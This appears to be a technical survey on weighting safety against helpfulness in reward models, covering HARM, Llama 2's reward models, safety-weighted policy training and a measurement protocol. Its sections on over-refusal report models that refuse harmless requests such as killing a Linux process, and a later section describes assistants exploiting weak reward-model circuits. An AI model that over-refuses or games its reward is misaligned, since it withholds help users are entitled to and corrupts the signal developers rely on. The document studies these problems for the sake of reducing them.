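Some good answers have to mention offensive material. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of why a social media post is hateful. Four language models wrote three explanations for each of 30,899 posts. The first was based on the post alone, the second also on whether people had found the post offensive, and the third on all of that plus the targeted group and the stereotype.

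ArmoRM scored the third explanation above the second in only 28% of cases, and another reward model did so in 23%. Rewards also rose with measures of inoffensive language, and sanitised explanations received 37% higher rewards on average. A moderation assistant trained on such a reward would learn to leave out the stereotype that makes a post hateful.

HARM leaves ArmoRM's scores unchanged and learns a new way to combine them. One small network selects and weights the scores for offensive posts, another does so for the rest, and a third sets how the two are mixed. Unlike ArmoRM's gate, these networks use the scores of the explanation itself. After training, HARM ranked the third explanation above the second in 79% of cases and above the first in 87%. It also gave coherence and complexity more weight than before.

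The improvement shows that ArmoRM's 19 scores contained enough information to tell the explanations apart, so the problem was partly how ArmoRM combined them. The improvement is weaker evidence that HARM agrees with people. In a check of 200 cases, annotators preferred the third explanation to the second for 59% of offensive posts and to the first for 60%. HARM follows the assumed order far more consistently than the annotators did, probably because its training pairs came from that order. Vecchi and colleagues also did not train an assistant with HARM, and one trained that way might learn to add stereotypes where they explain nothing.

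### Safety mixed with other preferences

Combination weights are hardest to choose when one score mixes safety with something else. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, simulated agents had to complete tasks without entering unsafe areas or breaking speed limits. The researchers learned a reward $\hat r$ from the preferences of users who agreed about safety but wanted different things, and combined it with the reward for a new task:

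$$r' = (1-\omega)\,r_{\text{task}} + \omega\,\hat r$$

When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, a weight of 0.9 kept the agents safe but favoured that group's tasks, while a weight of 0.1 left many safety violations.

One theorem in the paper explains why the learned reward still favoured safe behaviour despite the imbalance. If every user's dislike of unsafe behaviour outweighs any difference in personal taste, the learned reward ranks all safe behaviour above all unsafe behaviour, given enough data. Another theorem gives a share of the data above which one group determines the entire ranking. With ten possible behaviours and no further assumptions, that share is 90%. A group with ten times as much data as the only other group has 91%, just above that threshold.

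Even with balanced preferences, no single weight worked on every task. At $\omega = 0.5$, the agent earned full reward with no violations on one task. On another, it earned 44% of the reward of an agent with access to the true safety signal and committed 11% as many violations as an agent that ignored safety. Averaged over six tasks, the reward was 82% and the violations 5%. When the researchers instead learned $\hat r$ from preferences about safety alone and added it to the task reward, the figures were 104% and 1%.

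This is a good reason to label harms separately, even when the labels are few. A head that learns only from self-harm labels is less likely to add a preference for long answers or a formal tone to the reward. The evidence comes mainly from simulated control tasks in which all users had the same view of safety. In a small language test with an 80-to-20 split between two users, a weight of 0.25 lowered the safety cost only from 0.24 to 0.22.

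### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta's separate reward models for Llama 2 show how much a safety score can differ from an overall one. Each was also trained on some of the other's data. According to *Llama 2*, Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of its safety data and public data.

The two models have similar average accuracy, but the gap is wider on pairs in which annotators called one response significantly better. On safety pairs of this kind, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. On helpfulness pairs of this kind, the safety model was right 64.6% of the time and the helpfulness model 80.7%. Using the safety score as the whole reward, instead of the helpfulness score, would therefore lower accuracy by about 16 points on these helpfulness pairs and raise it by about 4 on these safety pairs.

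Separate backbones prevent the two losses from damaging each other's features, but the developer still has to combine the scores. In Meta's safety data, both responses were safe in 47% of pairs, and only 18% paired a safe response with an unsafe one. A ranking loss trains the model to separate even two safe responses, so their safety scores can differ for reasons that have little to do with harm. Those differences affect the reward when the safety score is added to it. A calibrated probability of harm avoids this because it is close to zero for both responses.

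### Over-refusal

An assistant over-refuses when it declines harmless requests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several models released in 2023 that gave too much importance to single words and so refused questions such as how to kill a Linux process. The most prominent discussion of the problem concerned Llama 2's chat models.

A reward model can teach this behaviour directly. Li, Chen and colleagues trained a single-score model only on safety comparisons, starting from ordinary Llama weights. It ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly on prompts that an assistant should refuse, but only 13.6% on harmless prompts with alarming words. When they started from an existing reward model instead, accuracy on the harmless prompts rose to 60.0%. The first model averaged 66.6% over the safety tasks, which makes its failure on harmless prompts look milder.

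Training a policy on a safety-only reward has a similar drawback. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a judge model's probability that a response is safe as the reward. In two Llama runs, HarmBench attacks succeeded only 4.0% and 15.3% of the time after training. But all 15 saved versions of the model lost to the original on AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of answers to general instructions. Adding a helpfulness term on harmless and general prompts raised the win rates to 59.4% and 53.2%, and attack success stayed the same or fell in three of four runs. With a Qwen model, the trained version still lost to the original. Reducing the judge's probability to a yes-or-no verdict weakened the safety gain, which is another reason to keep calibrated probabilities in the reward.

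A large safety weight need not cause refusals if the safety score is accurate. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers assistants that read images, uses a reward of this form, apart from a small term for short dialogues:

$$R = w_s R_{\text{safe}} + w_h R_{\text{help}} - w_o R_{\text{over}}$$

$R_{\text{over}}$ is 1 if the assistant refuses a harmless request. On such a request, a refusal earns $w_s - w_o$. Suppose the judge wrongly calls a fully helpful answer unsafe with probability $e$. The answer then earns $(1-e)w_s + w_h$ on average, so refusing pays only if

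$$e\,w_s > w_h + w_o$$

With $w_h = w_o = 1$ and $w_s = 10$, the judge has to be wrong more than 20% of the time. With $w_s = 40$, that threshold falls to 5%. The safety weight multiplies the effect of false alarms, which are most likely for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The paper recommends a safety weight much larger than the over-refusal weight, because with nearly equal weights the assistant swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. That recommendation depends on the judge raising few false alarms.

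The amount of safety data acts much like a weight on safety. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning three assistants on mathematics and found that better safety generally came with more refusals of harmless requests. With the BeaverTails data set, however, safety worsened as the share grew, possibly because of noisy labels. With another data set, a few examples were enough, and adding more sometimes made attacks succeed more often. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) varied the amounts of safety data and of examples that counter over-refusal, and chose 1,200 of each as the best balance, though the best amounts will differ for other models and data.

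The kind of data may matter more than the amount. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that 248 harmless examples built around the phrases that triggered refusals reduced over-refusal far more than about 22,000 general instructions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained assistants on reasons for declining, without the refusal statement, and found fewer false refusals at every size from 256 to 2,048 examples. *Command A* (2025), which describes an enterprise language model, split its data into requests to refuse and requests to answer to balance them separately. It found preference tuning crucial for limiting over-refusal, but less efficient than ordinary fine-tuning at making the model safer.

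A developer can also leave the safety score out on general prompts. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the judge scores safety prompts for both safety and helpfulness, and general prompts for task performance alone. This prevents false alarms on ordinary requests, but a harmful response to an ordinary request then gets no safety penalty. A gate that reads only the prompt fails in the same case.

All these experiments except the one on the single-score reward model changed the assistant's training or its reward. They show what too much safety weight can do, but they don't measure how much a weighted harm head damages a shared reward backbone.

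### Rare cases and reward hacking

Policy training tests a rare-harm head harder than a fixed test set does, because it moves the assistant towards whatever scores well. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 responses encourage self-harm, and the head catches 800 of them. If training makes the kinds it catches 90% less common and leaves the kinds it misses unchanged, 280 harmful responses remain, and the head catches 80 of them. Harmful responses have fallen by 72%, but recall has fallen from 80% to 29%. Recall falls here even though training has not made the missed kinds more common. It can do so if they also score well on helpfulness.

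Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes an explanation inside the network. On this account, reward models develop specialised circuits, groups of neurons that work together, for rare kinds of input. These circuits get little training, so their scores are unreliable, and the assistant learns to exploit them. The paper states a bound on the error on rare inputs:

$$L_{\text{rare}} \leq L_{\text{common}} + C\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{C}_{\text{rare}}|\,\log(1/\delta)}{N_{\text{rare}}}} + \beta\,\text{Div}$$

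$N_{\text{rare}}$ is the number of rare training examples, $|\mathcal{C}_{\text{rare}}|$ is the number of specialised circuits, and $\text{Div}$ measures how much these circuits differ from the circuits for common inputs. $C$ and $\beta$ are constants, and the bound is meant to hold with probability $1-\delta$. Going from 50 rare examples to 5,000 would make the middle term ten times smaller.

The proposed method looks for neurons that respond more to rare inputs, changes their activity to check that they affect the reward, and then generates extra training examples that activate the weakest circuits. It also gradually raises the weight of rare examples during training. The position paper includes no experiments and doesn't prove the bound, so both the explanation and the method remain hypotheses. Liu acknowledges that real circuits may overlap or change with the input.

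The proposal's penalty on the variance of each weak circuit's activity could weaken a self-harm head, because it would push each circuit to respond alike to all rare inputs. The head needs different activity to separate a response that encourages self-harm from one that offers help in the same conversation. A first test could disable the suspected circuits and check whether recall on new positives falls while helpfulness accuracy stays the same. A further test would have to show that the assistant's exploits pass through those circuits.

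Fresh labels address the problem regardless of what causes it. *Llama 2* reports that Meta collected comparisons weekly and gathered new ones using the latest assistant before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on.

### A protocol for measuring the effects

A developer who adds weight to a rare harm needs to measure detection, the effect on harmless prompts and the assistant's behaviour after training.

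The most useful measure of detection is recall at a fixed false-positive rate, computed separately for each harm. With 10,000 harmless responses and a rate of 0.1%, the developer sets the threshold so that ten harmless responses score above it, then measures the share of harmful responses that do. If extra weight on positive examples only shifts every logit by the same amount, this recall doesn't change, so an increase indicates better ranking, apart from chance. Pooling the harms can hide a complete failure. If the toxicity head detects 95% of 970 positives and the self-harm head detects none of 30, the pooled recall is still 92%.

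The rarer the harm, the lower the false-positive rate has to be for most flags to be correct. If 0.04% of responses are harmful, only 24% of flags are correct at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 80%.

A perfect result on a small test set proves little. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses among $n$ independent positives is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

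$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a head catches all 30 of 30 positives, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 9.5%, so it could still miss almost one harmful response in ten. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would require it to catch all of 299 positives. If 1% of responses are harmful, finding that many would take about 30,000 random checks. A targeted search needs fewer checks, but the limit then applies only to the kinds of harm that the search can find.

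For harmless prompts, the developer can compare three scores on the same human-ranked pairs. Suppose the helpfulness head ranks 72.0% of the pairs correctly when trained without extra safety weight and 71.2% when trained with it, and the second model's combined reward ranks 69.0% correctly. The 0.8-point drop is the change in the helpfulness score. The other 2.2 points are lost because of the harm scores and their combination weights, and the developer may be able to recover them without retraining the backbone. Repeating the training with several random seeds shows whether 0.8 points exceeds ordinary variation. The developer should also test harmless prompts that contain alarming words and report those results separately, because averaging them with ordinary chat would hide errors like those of the single-score safety model.

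The last step is to train the assistant with each reward, using the same prompts and training settings, and have people check the new responses. The main measures are the share of harmful responses, the share of harmless requests refused, and the quality of the answers, judged by something other than the reward model used in training. If a sample of 3,000 responses contains no harmful ones, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harm rate is still about 0.1%, so developers also need risky prompts to compare rare failures.

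An assistant with a low refusal rate is not necessarily helpful. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared two ways of labelling the same training pairs. One led to 5.1 percentage points fewer refusals on harmless prompts, but 70.6% of the responses to those prompts reached the length limit, compared with 66.1% for the other. Some of the additional answers may have been incomplete, which the refusal rate does not measure.
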